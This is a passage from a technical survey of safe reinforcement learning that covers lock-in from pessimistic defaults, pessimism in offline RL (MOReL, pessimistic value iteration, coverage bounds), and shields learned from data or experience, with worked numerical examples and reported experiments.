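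The proof shows that the agent must keep trying every course of action that remains available. Suppose it tried one only 20 times and then gave it up, although the opportunity kept returning. A second environment could behave exactly like the real one until the 21st attempt and pay the maximal reward from then on. The agent would have the same history in both, so it would also give up in the second and miss the permanent reward. It would then not be asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for any finite number of attempts. The agent therefore makes infinitely many attempts, and if each has at least a probability ε of destroying it, its chance of surviving n of them is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows.

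A second theorem has a slightly weaker conclusion and covers agents that are optimal only on average over time. Together, the two theorems apply to the three agents that Cohen and colleagues single out as the most interesting with such guarantees. For these three, the result holds even without the No Heaven Assumption.

The result depends heavily on the range of environments that the agent must be ready for. R-max is built for MDPs with fixed probabilities, where an action is no more likely to lead to a large reward on the 21st attempt than on the first, and it stops testing an action after m trials. But if the action leads to a trap, one trial is enough, and Cohen and colleagues note that agents designed for low regret in trap-free MDPs are well known to fall into traps where these exist. The word "incapacitated" also covers some outcomes that a designer would welcome. For example, if a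 correct shield counts as part of the environment, destruction is inaccessible from the start, and the agent can try everything that remains without risk. But that shield has to be built from prior knowledge, which is missing when the model must be learned.

The theorem implies that an agent that can be destroyed, and has only its own experience to learn from, cannot be sure of both surviving intact and eventually finding the best behaviour. Some lock-in is therefore unavoidable for a cautious learned shield, because it has to leave some actions untried, and some of those may be good.

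A Bayes-optimal agent, which weighs all possibilities by their probability, makes this trade by itself. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a prior probability of one half that this step never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103, and another attempt has an expected value below 0.46. The agent then rationally locks in to action 0, without any shield, even if action 1 would have started giving rewards at step 101.

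### Recent work on mistakes that cannot be undone

Two recent papers on irreversible mistakes don't assume the best about untried actions. One of them, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), covers MDPs in which some states can't be reached from others. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm but asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. If what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones, its average regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help both go to zero. UCRL2 can't guarantee vanishing average regret without a finite diameter, but this method can because the agent doesn't have to be the first to try a dangerous action. A later section covers mentors in detail.

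*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests a pessimistic agent. In one experiment, two actions give a reward with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent doesn't know which is which. With some probability the world is risky, in which case the 0.7 action is also a trap. Unlike the Bayesian agents, the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the risky world and prepares for the worse of the two worlds. When the world was relatively safe, the infra-Bayesian agent had substantially higher regret than the Bayesian agents.

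## Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

R-max and UCRL2 can be optimistic about untried actions because acting exposes their mistakes. An offline learner must produce a policy from a fixed data set, such as hospital records or logs of human driving, without taking any actions itself. It cannot use experience to correct its estimate of an untried action before somebody deploys the policy. Much of the research on offline learning therefore uses a pessimistic default, and there are good theoretical reasons for it in this setting.

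### Why the highest estimate misleads

Suppose that 100 actions are all worth 0 on average, and that individual results vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the data contain one trial of each action, the highest of the 100 results is about 2.5 on average. A learner that picks the action with the highest estimate will therefore put its value at about 2.5, when its true value is 0. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest one is usually inflated by noise. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this a spurious correlation, because the learner's choice depends on the same random errors that distort its estimates.

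The problem is worst when the data cover some actions well and others badly. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the best action always gives a reward of 0.5, while every other action gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Suppose the data contain thousands of trials of the best action and a single trial of each of ten others. There is a 94% chance that at least one of the ten gave a reward of 1. If one did, the learner picks an action worth 0.25 on average, despite ample evidence for a better one. A larger data set does not necessarily help. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, for every data set size from 500 entries upwards, there is a decision problem in which the best action supplies at least 90% of the data and the learner's average reward is still almost 0.3 below the best action's.

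In large problems the learner usually fits a neural network, which outputs a prediction for every state-action pair, including those with no data to average. The search for the best policy then favours pairs whose predictions are too high. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) describes how the performance of policies that go outside the data can be greatly overestimated. The errors compound over many steps, because a planner can string together several transitions that exist only in the learned model.

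### MOReL and its halting state

The closest offline counterpart to a shield with a pessimistic default is an algorithm that Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, introduced. It works in four steps:

1. It learns a model of the environment's transitions from the data.
2. It marks each state-action pair as known or unknown. A pair is known if the learned distribution over next states is guaranteed to be within α of the true one. The distance here is total variation, the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event.
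3. It builds a pessimistic MDP. Known pairs behave as in the learned model. Every unknown pair leads with certainty to an extra state, HALT, where the agent stays for ever and receives a reward of −κ at each step.
4. It computes the best policy for the pessimistic MDP.

HALT plays the same role as the unsafe sink that a designer can use to complete an untried row. It is the opposite of R-max's imaginary state. Kidambi and colleagues mention R-max as an earlier algorithm that divided pairs into known and unknown but did not use this division for pessimism.

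Unlike a shield, MOReL sets no limit on how likely an action may be to lead to unexplored territory. It may keep a familiar action that does so 3% of the time if the reward makes up for the penalty. It also doesn't measure danger separately from reward. A well-documented accident is penalized only as much as the reward function specifies, while an unexplored but harmless action receives the full penalty.

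The guarantee in step 2 is hard to obtain for a neural network, so the experiments use a substitute. Kidambi and colleagues train four networks on the same data, with different starting weights and data orderings. If any two networks' predictions of the next state differ by more than a set amount, the state-action pair counts as unknown. An untried pair can therefore count as known if it resembles pairs in the data closely enough for the predictions to agree. This violates one of the three conditions in the proof of lock-in, that only trials of a pair count as evidence about it. The substitute also weakens the guarantee, because networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction.

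For the idealised algorithm, Kidambi and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward the learned policy loses compared with the best one. Take κ equal to R_max, here the largest reward in absolute value, with γ again the discount factor. The loss is at most

ε + 4R_max/(1 − γ) · D + 4γR_max/(1 − γ)² · α + 2R_max/(1 − γ) · E[γ^T].

Here ε is the planner's error and D is the error in the learned distribution of starting states. T is the number of steps until the best policy, acting in the real environment, first uses an unknown pair. More data push D and α towards zero, but the last term remains if the policy that collected the data never goes where the best policy would go.

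With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the value of a policy lies between −100 and 100. If the best policy uses an unknown pair at its first step, T is 0 and the last term is 200, the width of the whole range, so the bound guarantees nothing. If it first uses one after 100 steps, the term is 73, and after 500 steps it is 1.3. If it never uses one, the term is zero, however many other pairs are unknown. In the example of the harmless action a and the untried action b, the best policy starts with b, so T is 0, which is the worst case.

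No algorithm could do much better in the worst case, because Kidambi and colleagues construct MDPs in which every policy learned from the data alone loses as much as their bound allows, up to a logarithmic factor. However, they guarantee that with enough data, the learned policy is at least about as good as the policy that collected the data.

The 2020 experiments with MOReL used simulated walking robots. MOReL had the best average score in 12 of 20 combinations of robot and data set, against 5 for the strongest earlier method. Its performance depended heavily on the coverage of the data. For the robot Ant, it scored 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy and 1,001 with the same amount of data from a random one. Planning without the halting state worked better than the theory might suggest, matching some earlier offline methods. But on three of the four robots, its performance could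 drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of improvement, as the planner began to exploit errors in the model. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the quality of the data set as an upper limit on what offline methods can achieve.

### A penalty that shrinks with data

MOReL treats each state-action pair as either known or unknown. Jin and colleagues replace this division with a penalty that depends on how uncertain each estimate is. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, handles tasks with a fixed number of steps, H, and works backwards from the last step. For each pair, it estimates the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, then subtracts a penalty, Γ. It raises negative results to zero and caps high ones at the most the agent could still earn. It then picks the action with the highest result in each state and moves one step back.

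The penalties must be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, no estimate is off by more than its penalty. If every pair has its own entry in the model, Jin and colleagues' formula makes the penalty proportional to 1/√(N(s, a) + 1). An untried pair scores 0, the lowest possible value when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Optimistic algorithms add a term of the same form instead of subtracting it.

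If the penalties are valid, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

2 · Σ E*[Γ_h(s_h, a_h)], summed over the steps h = 1, …, H,

where E* averages over the states and actions that the best policy encounters. Only the uncertainty along the best policy's path counts. Any number of badly documented actions elsewhere make no difference to the bound.

A task with one step shows why. Let μ(i) be the true value of action i and μ̂(i) its estimate, which is off by at most Γ(i). Call the best action i*, and let j be the action with the highest value of μ̂ − Γ. Then

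μ(j) ≥ μ̂(j) − Γ(j) ≥ μ̂(i*) − Γ(i*) ≥ μ(i*) − 2Γ(i*).

The first and last inequalities hold because no estimate is off by more than its penalty, and the middle one holds because the learner chose j over i*. If the learner had picked the action with the highest estimate instead, the same reasoning would bound the loss by Γ(i*) + Γ(j), and Γ(j) can be large because j may have been tried only once, with a lucky result.

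Jin and colleagues also show that their method is close to the best possible for linear MDPs, a class in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. The remaining gap consists of factors that depend on the number of features and the number of steps.

### Covering one policy is enough

Older theory for offline learning usually required the data to cover every policy that the learner might consider. Rashidinejad and colleagues replace this with a condition on a single policy. Let d(s, a) be the share of time that a policy spends on a pair, with later steps discounted, and let μ(s, a) now be the pair's share of the data. The policy's coverage constant C is the smallest number for which

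d(s, a) ≤ C · μ(s, a) for every state-action pair.

If the policy collected the data, C is 1. If the task is a single choice and the policy always takes an action that makes up a tenth of the data, C is 10. If the policy uses any pair that the data can never contain, C is infinite.

For a single choice, a pessimistic learner with N data points loses on the order of √(C/N) compared with the best action, ignoring logarithmic factors. If C is 10 instead of 1, the same guarantee requires ten times as much data. The bound also holds relative to any other action, using that action's own C, so the learner does almost as well as the best action that the data cover well, even if the overall best is missing. For MDPs, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove comparable bounds that also depend on the number of states and the length of the task.

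The offline rule for a single choice gives an untried action an estimate of 0 and a penalty of 1, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. In the example of a and b, with rewards divided by ten and an error probability of 1%, action a scores about 0.06 after 2,000 trials and the untried b scores −1, so the learner picks a. Four trials of b without an accident would raise its score to about 0.13, and the learner would switch to b. The robust shield needed at least 104 trials because it has to establish that b's risk is below 5%. The offline rule needs only four because it just has to establish that b earns more than a, and the gap is wide.

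Copying the most frequent action is sometimes a better use of the data than pessimism. If the best action accounts for more than half of all entries, the expected loss from copying shrinks exponentially as the data set grows. If it does not, copying fails completely. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, for a single choice, no setting of their penalty is optimal both when this condition holds and when it doesn't.

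### Optimistic rules have the same worst case

These results do not show that optimism is worse. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied a single choice among k actions, where the data contain n(i) ≥ 1 trials of action i. They considered all rules that pick the action with the highest value of

average result + α/√n(i).

The rule is pessimistic when α is negative, neutral when it is zero, and optimistic when it is positive. For a wide range of α on both sides of zero, the rule is minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, meaning that no other rule has a much smaller worst-case expected loss.

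Pessimistic and optimistic rules have different worst cases, which are about equally bad. A pessimistic rule fails if the best action has the fewest trials, and an optimistic rule fails if a bad action does. Xiao and colleagues also show that no rule can be close to the best possible on every problem. Any rule that is optimal on one problem loses arbitrarily more than necessary on some other.

What then favours pessimism is that its bad cases are rarer. Suppose that m of the k actions have unlimited data, the others have one trial each, and chance decides which are which. Xiao and colleagues prove that the pessimistic rule has the lower bound on its loss with probability at least

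1 − m!(k − m)!/k!.

With ten actions, five of them well tried, the pessimistic rule has a 99.6% chance of coming out ahead. The optimistic rule comes out ahead only if the well-tried actions are exactly the five worst. With only two actions the formula gives 50%, so neither rule is favoured. The proof compares upper bounds on the losses, which might have ranked the rules differently from the losses themselves, but simulations with 100 actions showed the same pattern. The pessimistic rule did best when the data favoured a good action, and the optimistic rule when the data neglected the good ones.

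Pessimism usually works better on real data sets than on data from randomly chosen actions, because the people who produced the real data, such as doctors and drivers, were trying to choose well. A log of mostly bad actions is still possible.

The theorem also excludes untried actions, the case that matters most for a shield, because it requires at least one trial of every action. If a known action gives a reward of 0.5 and an untried action gives either 0 or 1, either choice can lose 0.5 relative to the other, so the two errors are equally bad in terms of reward. They differ under a safety specification, which limits accidents but not missed opportunities. For a shield, this difference is a stronger argument for pessimism than any of the bounds on reward.

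### A shield built from a data set

The offline shield of Galesloot and colleagues applies pessimism to safety. The designer supplies the data, the transition graph, and lists of unsafe states and target states. The specification requires the agent to reach a target without first entering an unsafe state. The method builds an interval MDP from the counts in the data, and the shield permits an action if its worst-case probability of meeting the specification is above 1 − θ.

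The agent does not act during offline learning, so the shield restricts the search for a policy instead of a moving agent. Galesloot and colleagues add the shield to safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), an existing method that starts from the baseline policy that collected the data. Among actions recorded more than a set number of times in a given state, SPIBB may shift probability to the one that looks best. For rarer actions, it keeps the baseline's probability. SPIBB thus handles untried actions by copying the baseline, which is safe only if the baseline is. The shielded version removes this assumption by taking every blocked action out of the baseline and spreading its probability evenly over the permitted ones before improving the result.

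The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action the shield permits is also safe in the real MDP, meaning that the agent could still meet the threshold after taking it. Like other shields of this type, it ignores risks the agent has already taken. The theorem assumes that every state has at least one action that passes the shield's test. Where no action passes, the shield uses the same fallback as Brorholt and colleagues' shield, and the guarantee no longer applies.

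Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with δ set to 10%. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times and reported the average reward across all runs and across the ten worst.

| Task | States | Tolerated risk θ | With the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs with traps | 50 | 20% | Average reward slightly below zero with little data, but better than without the shield |
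| Wet Chicken (a boat above a waterfall) | 26 | 20% | Average reward stays above zero |
| Frozen Lake (a grid with holes) | 64 | 20% | Policies with negative reward almost never occur |
| Pacman (a maze with two ghosts) | about 118,000 | 1% | The worst 1% of runs beat the unshielded average at every data size |

In all four tasks, only unsafe states carry a negative reward, so a negative score means that the policy sometimes reaches an unsafe state. The shield helped most when data were scarce, and with large data sets the unshielded methods caught up. On Frozen Lake, the shielded methods with little data produced policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal, because the shield treats untried actions as unsafe by default. It became more permissive as the data grew.

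It is less clear how much of this success comes from the guarantee. Suppose an action in a random MDP with 800 possible transitions has four possible outcomes, one of them a trap and the others safe. With the settings of Galesloot and colleagues, this action would need 156 accident-free trials before its worst-case risk fell below 20%. SPIBB starts to rely on its estimate for the same action after four trials. In Pacman, where the tolerated risk is 1%, any action that could run into a ghost would need about 80,000 trials without a collision. With small data sets, then, many states probably have no action that passes the test. The benefit in such cases must come largely from the transition graph, which shows where accidents are possible, and from the rule that permits the safest available action.

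The first sample of each action comes from the baseline, which acts at random half of the time in three of the tasks and 95% of the time in Wet Chicken. The data set therefore includes many falls and collisions from running the baseline without a shield. Because of the random moves, a growing data set eventually covers every action in every state that the baseline can reach, and the shield should approach the true-model shield in those states. The experiments show this indirectly. In some tasks, the shielded baseline earned less reward as the data set grew, because the intervals narrowed and riskier actions began to pass the fixed threshold.

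### What changes when new data can arrive

However pessimistic an offline shield is, it doesn't affect its own data, because the baseline has already collected them. This changes if a company deploys the shielded policy, logs what it does for a year and rebuilds the shield from the new log, which has no entries for the blocked actions. The method is then online, and the shield's pessimistic default determines which data are collected.

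The one-step argument for pessimism shows exactly what goes wrong. It bounds the loss by 2Γ(i*), twice the uncertainty about the best action. An optimistic learner picks the action j with the highest value of μ̂ + Γ, and for it the same kind of argument gives

μ(i*) ≤ μ̂(i*) + Γ(i*) ≤ μ̂(j) + Γ(j) ≤ μ(j) + 2Γ(j).

An optimistic learner's loss is at most twice its uncertainty about the action it has chosen, j. Online, each choice of j adds a trial of j, so the uncertainty and the bound both shrink. A pessimistic learner's bound depends on its uncertainty about the best action, i*, which it may never choose, so more trials of other actions need not reduce it. Offline, the data are fixed, so neither uncertainty can change. Pessimism then gives the better bound whenever the data cover the best action more thoroughly than the action an optimistic learner would pick. Optimistic learners tend to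 pick actions with few trials.

Researchers run into this conflict when they train a policy offline and then continue training it online. The offline phase usually produces a critic, a network that estimates the value of each action, and researchers must decide what to do with it in the online phase. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* lists several methods for this transition, including a 2023 method that still learns conservative values but makes them more suitable for later fine-tuning.

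*Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared an inherited critic with one that starts from scratch when the online phase begins. The new critic's value estimates rose quickly, while the inherited critic's stayed lower and less accurate throughout the online phase. This is only indirect evidence about penalties for untried actions, because the methods compared contain no explicit penalty. The paper attributes the low values to the data, in which many mediocre attempts lower the estimates for the states and actions that precede them. If this unintended pessimism persists into the online phase, a deliberate penalty may well persist too.

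*Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the offline critic and adds a second one for the online phase. A randomly initialised critic can do harm at first, so the method pre-trains the second one on both the offline data and a first batch of online data.

It is sometimes better to keep what the agent learned offline. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, argue that fine-tuning should preserve whichever is stronger, the trained policy or the data set, while staying flexible enough to learn something new. Their experiments clearly matched this prediction in 45 of 63 cases and contradicted it in 3. A design that worked well in one setting could fail completely in another, so a general rule such as "drop the pessimism once the agent goes online" is hard to defend.

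A low value estimate restricts an agent less than a shield does. It lowers an action's ranking, but many agents sometimes choose at random, so they still try the action occasionally and can revise the estimate. A shield removes the action from the random choices too.

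## Two shields learned from experience that let untried actions through

A shield that learns its model while the agent trains can avoid lock-in by giving up the pessimistic default. Two systems published in 2022 let untried actions through during training, because both research groups saw that blocking every action the shield had no data on would stop the agent from exploring. One of the systems restores the pessimistic default after training.

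### From action sequences to a model

In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) built a shield for environments where the designer knows nothing in advance except how to recognise a violation. While the agent trains, the system records every action and its result. At regular intervals, it computes a new model and shield from these records.

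The model has no probabilities. Waga and colleagues treat the environment as a second player, as in the safety game described earlier, and assume that the shield can observe each of the environment's moves afterwards. In their version of the water tank, the agent opens or closes the valve, and the environment then picks the inflow and the outflow. The two moves together determine the next water level.

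The system builds its model with a variant of RPNI (regular positive and negative inference), an algorithm from the early 1990s that infers a state machine from examples. The plain algorithm works in three steps:

1. It arranges the recorded episodes in a tree. Each node stands for one history of moves since the start of the episode, and histories that begin alike share a branch until they diverge.
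2. It goes through the nodes from the shortest history to the longest and compares each with the nodes it has already kept as states. Two nodes are compatible if no sequence of moves has produced different results from them.
3. It merges each node with a compatible state, or keeps it as a new state if there is none.

Suppose a robot has reached two spots by different routes. At the first, turning left and driving forward went well, but reversing led to a crash. At the second, turning left and driving forward had the same results, but the robot has never reversed. Because these results don't conflict, RPNI merges the two spots into one state, and the shield then blocks reversing at the second spot too. Without merging, the model would treat every history as a separate place, and the robot could crash again at the first spot after arriving by another route.

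### Why the plain version blocked too much

If a state has no recorded transition for an action, then in the standard safety game that action has no outcome that keeps the agent in the winning region, so the shield blocks it. Waga and colleagues object that there is no evidence against such an action, and that blocking it violates the principle of interfering as little as possible. They therefore send every missing transition to an added state that always counts as safe. The shield still blocks an action if any recorded response of the environment leads to a violation, even if many other recorded responses are harmless.

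The imaginary state makes the shield slow to block actions that lead to danger several steps later. For example, a robot on a slope might have two actions to choose from at each move, but slide into a ravine after three moves whatever it does. Because the shield assumes that any untried action leads to safety, it keeps the robot off the slope only after the robot has tried both actions at every point on the way down. If the model treats every history as separate, this takes eight falls, and another eight if the robot reaches the slope by a different route. If RPNI has correctly merged the histories that end at the same height, two to four falls are enough.

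Merging caused the other problem. Early in training, most nodes have few branches, and a node without branches can't contradict anything. RPNI may then merge it with a state it has nothing to do with. If the robot once crashed by reversing in that state, the shield blocks reversing at the new node too. Waga and colleagues therefore require positive evidence of similarity. Two nodes can merge only if the records contain the same sequence of moves and results from both, and this sequence must be longer than a threshold. With L as the maximum length of an episode and M as the average length so far, the threshold is

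min(⌈L − M⌉ / M, 5).

In their driving task, an episode lasts at most 45 steps. When the car crashes after 9 steps on average, the threshold is 4, so two nodes need at least five matching steps. When the average reaches 30, the threshold is 0.5, so one matching step is enough.

Merging therefore gets easier as the agent improves, but it can still go wrong. If reversing is safe at the second spot, the robot can't find this out by trying it, because the shield blocks it. Some other action might produce different results at the two spots, which would separate them at the next update. If that never happens, the safe action stays blocked. The threshold makes this form of lock-in rarer but doesn't rule it out.

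Waga and colleagues prove that the shield is safe once the learned model covers everything the real system can do. RPNI learns such a model if it gets enough data of the right kind, but the shield may keep the agent from collecting that data. They argue that a smaller set of data is enough. If the agent eventually tries every action the shield allows, and episodes are long enough to reach every state, the data cover the permitted part of the system and the shield ends up blocking every unsafe action. This argument concerns only safety, so it does not guarantee that the shield will ever allow a safe action that it blocked because of a wrong merge.

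### Accidents in seven simulated tasks

The 2022 experiments compared the dynamic shield with no shield and with safe padding, an earlier method that also learns a model during training. Heck and colleagues describe safe padding as blocking actions that lead too close to unsafe states. Each training run lasted 100,000 to 500,000 steps, depending on the task. The table gives the number of training episodes with a violation, averaged over 30 runs.

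| Task | Violation | No shield | Safe padding | Dynamic shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | Tank full or empty, or valve switched too soon | 1,884 | 1,892 | 177 |
| Two robots in a grid | Hitting a wall or the other robot | 6,996 | 7,322 | 5,623 |
| Cliff walk | Stepping off the cliff | 1,493 | 1,529 | 478 |
| Taxi | Taxi breaks down after hitting a barrier | 8,723 | 2,057 | 38 |
| Self-driving car | Hitting a wall | 6,403 | 6,455 | 5,662 |
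| Sidewalk robot | Entering the roadway | 374 | 428 | 273 |
| Car racing | Leaving the road and spinning | 180 | 141 | 42 |

The dynamic shield had the fewest violations in every task, although the sidewalk results varied so much between runs that the difference there could be due to chance. The reductions ranged from 12% for the self-driving car to more than 99% for the taxi.

In the taxi and car-racing tasks, the shield could learn from milder incidents. A taxi that hits a barrier breaks down only some of the time, and the shield learned to prevent the collisions. In car racing, spins often follow several steps off the road, and the shield learned to keep the car from staying off that long. Letting untried actions through does less harm in tasks like these, because the first trial of a bad action often causes only a milder incident rather than a serious accident.

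Safe padding was the more cautious method, yet in five tasks it led to slightly more violations than using no shield. Waga and colleagues explain that it counts a state as safe only if every action there is harmless. As a result, there is often no action it can permit, and the agent then explores as if it had no shield.

The dynamic shield still left more than 5,000 violations in two tasks. It can block an action only after that action has led to an accident in a state that RPNI treats as equivalent to the current one. In five tasks, the best controllers trained with the dynamic shield earned the highest average reward of the three methods, but in the two-robot and sidewalk tasks they earned the lowest. Waga and colleagues think the shield probably blocked useful exploration in those two tasks because it resembled earlier accidents.

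### Self-loops during training and a sink afterwards

Waga and colleagues' shield must be able to observe the environment's random moves. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) removes this requirement by learning an MDP with transition probabilities. Its algorithm, IOAlergia, builds the same kind of tree but also counts how often each branch occurred. It merges two nodes if what followed them does not differ significantly in a statistical test, and it computes the probabilities from the pooled counts.

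The designer supplies a function that reduces each state to what matters for safety. In the experiments, which use grids with pits and slippery tiles, the function keeps only the tile's terrain and the directions of any adjacent pits. Data about one tile can therefore be used for a distant tile with the same features.

The agent starts training under a shield that allows every action. After every 1,000 episodes, the system learns an MDP from all records so far and computes a new shield for the next 1,000. The shield looks two steps ahead and blocks an action if its safety score is below 95% of the best score available in that state.

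During training, the system models an untried action as a self-loop. Tappler and colleagues reason that the model should assume an action with unknown effects leaves the safety of the state unchanged. For the shield used after training, they propose an unsafe sink instead, so that the shield blocks whatever the agent has not explored. They rule out the sink during training because it "would prohibit exploration".

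The self-loop can even force the agent to take an untried action. Suppose the robot stands on a slippery tile where the safest action has a 10% risk of falling into a pit, and an untried action has a real risk of 60%. The imagined self-loop gives the untried action a score of 1, so the shield requires a score of at least 0.95, and the familiar action scores only 0.90. The shield blocks the safer action and leaves the robot with the dangerous one until the next update replaces the self-loop with data. This should be rare in states the agent visits often, because it will have tried most actions there during the first 1,000 episodes.

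In the running example, b has a 2% risk and a high reward, and c is always fatal. The agent of Tappler and colleagues acts at random with a probability that starts at 40% and declines slowly. In the first 1,000 episodes, it would choose c at random about 127 times. It would also soon prefer b, which would cause about 15 more falls. The first learned shield then blocks c permanently but allows b, because after about 700 trials the estimated risk of b is close to the true 2%. A shield that re-estimated the risk after every trial blocked b in 39% of runs because of early bad luck. Waiting for 1,000 episodes before the first update makes this error very unlikely.

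States that the agent rarely visits have less protection. IOAlergia uses point estimates, so a single early fall in such a state can still get an action blocked, unless merging adds better results from similar states. An optimistic default helps only actions with no data.

### Results in 24 gridworlds

Tappler and colleagues tested the training shields in 24 gridworlds, three layouts in eight sizes each. Every run had 30 iterations of 1,000 episodes, and they repeated each experiment 30 times with and without a shield. The agent earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for entering a pit and lost half a point per step.

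In the zigzag layout, the straight path to the goal crosses slippery tiles next to pits, and a safe agent has to weave between them. The shield made almost no difference in the three smallest zigzag worlds. In the fourth, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents took about twice as long. In the two largest, unshielded agents did not reach the goal consistently even after 30,000 episodes. Violations fell as returns rose. Results varied more from run to run with the shield than without it, and in the largest world some shielded runs still had many violations at the end of training. Tappler and colleagues suspect that the learned models there missed some safety-relevant information.

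In the slippery-shortcut layout, the agent can save steps by crossing slippery tiles near pits. The shield made hardly any difference to returns or violations at any size. Tappler and colleagues suggest this is because the pits lie farther from the best routes, so the agent learns to avoid them without help.

The third layout has walls and pits in the way but fewer slippery tiles, and its results resemble those for the zigzag worlds. In the largest version, shielded agents reached the goal reliably in all 30 repetitions after about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded agents did not do so within 30,000. Shielding helped more when the learned model was smaller relative to the grid. In the three smallest worlds of this layout, the learned model had slightly more states than the grid has tiles, and the shield hardly helped. The benefit therefore seems to come largely from merging similar tiles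 in the learned model. One accident can then update the shield for many tiles, while the agent's own table of values has a separate entry for each.

### What the final shield keeps

Switching from self-loops to a sink lets the agent explore during training, because the shield never blocks an action merely for lack of data. But the shield does not guarantee safety during that time. Tappler and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has to experience some violations before the shield can prevent others.

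The final shield is permanent, so what it allows depends on which actions have data by the end of training. By the last episode, the agent acts at random only about 2% of the time, and most new data come from the route it already favors. Some safe actions off that route may have no data, so the final shield blocks them. This matters little while the task stays the same, because the agent doesn't need other routes. If somebody later moves the goal, the shield may block the safe route to it, and the agent can no longer collect the data needed to unblock that route.

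The sink applies only to untried actions, so the final shield may allow an action after a single lucky trial, whereas a robust shield that tolerates a 5% risk would require at least 104 trials. Tappler and colleagues report no separate test of the final shield, so it is unclear how many accidents it prevents or how much it reduces reward.

Heck and colleagues point out that shields with learned models could offer provable safety if the model's accuracy were formally guaranteed. IOAlergia has no such guarantee for finite data. The interval-based method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues provides one, but with too few samples it can't construct a shield that meets the required safety level.

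### A shield that blocks only proven mistakes

Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, go further than either system by making the optimistic default permanent. Their shield is a table of state-action pairs that have already led to a catastrophe. It blocks those pairs and allows everything else. They aim to ensure that an agent, or a fleet of agents with a shared table, never makes the same catastrophic mistake twice.

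This requires three assumptions, which Shperberg and colleagues call strong. The environment must be discrete, so that the same state can occur again. The table must fit in memory. And after a catastrophe, the agent must learn which action caused it. In the ravine example, the mistake was the step onto the slope, because after that no choice could have prevented the fall. Shperberg and colleagues suggest that a simulator could trace an accident back to such a step, or that experts could investigate it, as they do after plane crashes. With this information, the agent can add the right pair to the table after a single fall.

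With correct labels, the table never contains a safe action. The shield is therefore always at least as permissive as one that blocks exactly the catastrophic pairs, and it gets closer to that shield as it blocks more pairs. Unlike a shield with a pessimistic default, which starts out too restrictive and may stay so, this one starts out too permissive and needs one accident for each correction. If a thousand states each have one fatal action, the agent may have a thousand accidents before the shield is complete. The table is inadequate where even one such accident is unacceptable, because it blocks a pair only after that pair has caused an accident.

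Shperberg and colleagues mention Bloom filters as a way to save memory, but these would bring back a small amount of lock-in. A Bloom filter reports every stored entry as stored, but sometimes does the same for an entry that was never stored. A shield built on one would block a few safe actions by mistake, and the agent could not discover the error because it could not try them.

The experiments used a grid in which tiles sometimes turned to lava. About 94% of episodes had no lava, but the rest could have any of about 2 × 10²⁵ arrangements. The agents could not see the lava and received only a code that identified the arrangement, and the rarest arrangements all shared one code. No agent could encounter every arrangement, so the shield helped by covering the common ones early. Agents earned 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 1,000 for stepping into lava.

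In results averaged over five runs, only the shielded agent converged to the best policy. The same learning algorithm without a shield mostly learned to stand still. Shperberg and colleagues conjecture that it kept repeating mistakes and receiving the large penalty until not moving seemed best. This resembles the hot stove effect. The table prevents it by ruling out the specific mistake, so the agent can keep moving elsewhere. Two versions of a risk-averse algorithm had fewer accidents than the shielded agent, but only because they hardly moved.

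Ten agents sharing one table converged about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables and made fewer mistakes as a group. Sharing spreads the first trials among the agents, although some agent still has to make each mistake.

The table can't generalise, so an entry for lava on one tile doesn't cover lava on the next. *A Rule-based Shield*, a 2022 follow-up by Shperberg, Liu and colleagues, replaces the list of pairs with rules that also block other mistakes leading to the same catastrophe. On a driving problem with several tasks, the rules significantly reduced unsafe outcomes and improved reward. Unlike the table, though, they can cause lock-in, because a rule that is too broad can block a safe action that hasn't been tried.

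### A default between the two

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) monitors agents driven by large language models, such as a household robot that takes spoken instructions. It describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen, and learns a model by counting how often one situation followed another in recordings of earlier runs. While the agent works, ProbGuard uses this model to estimate the probability that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold.

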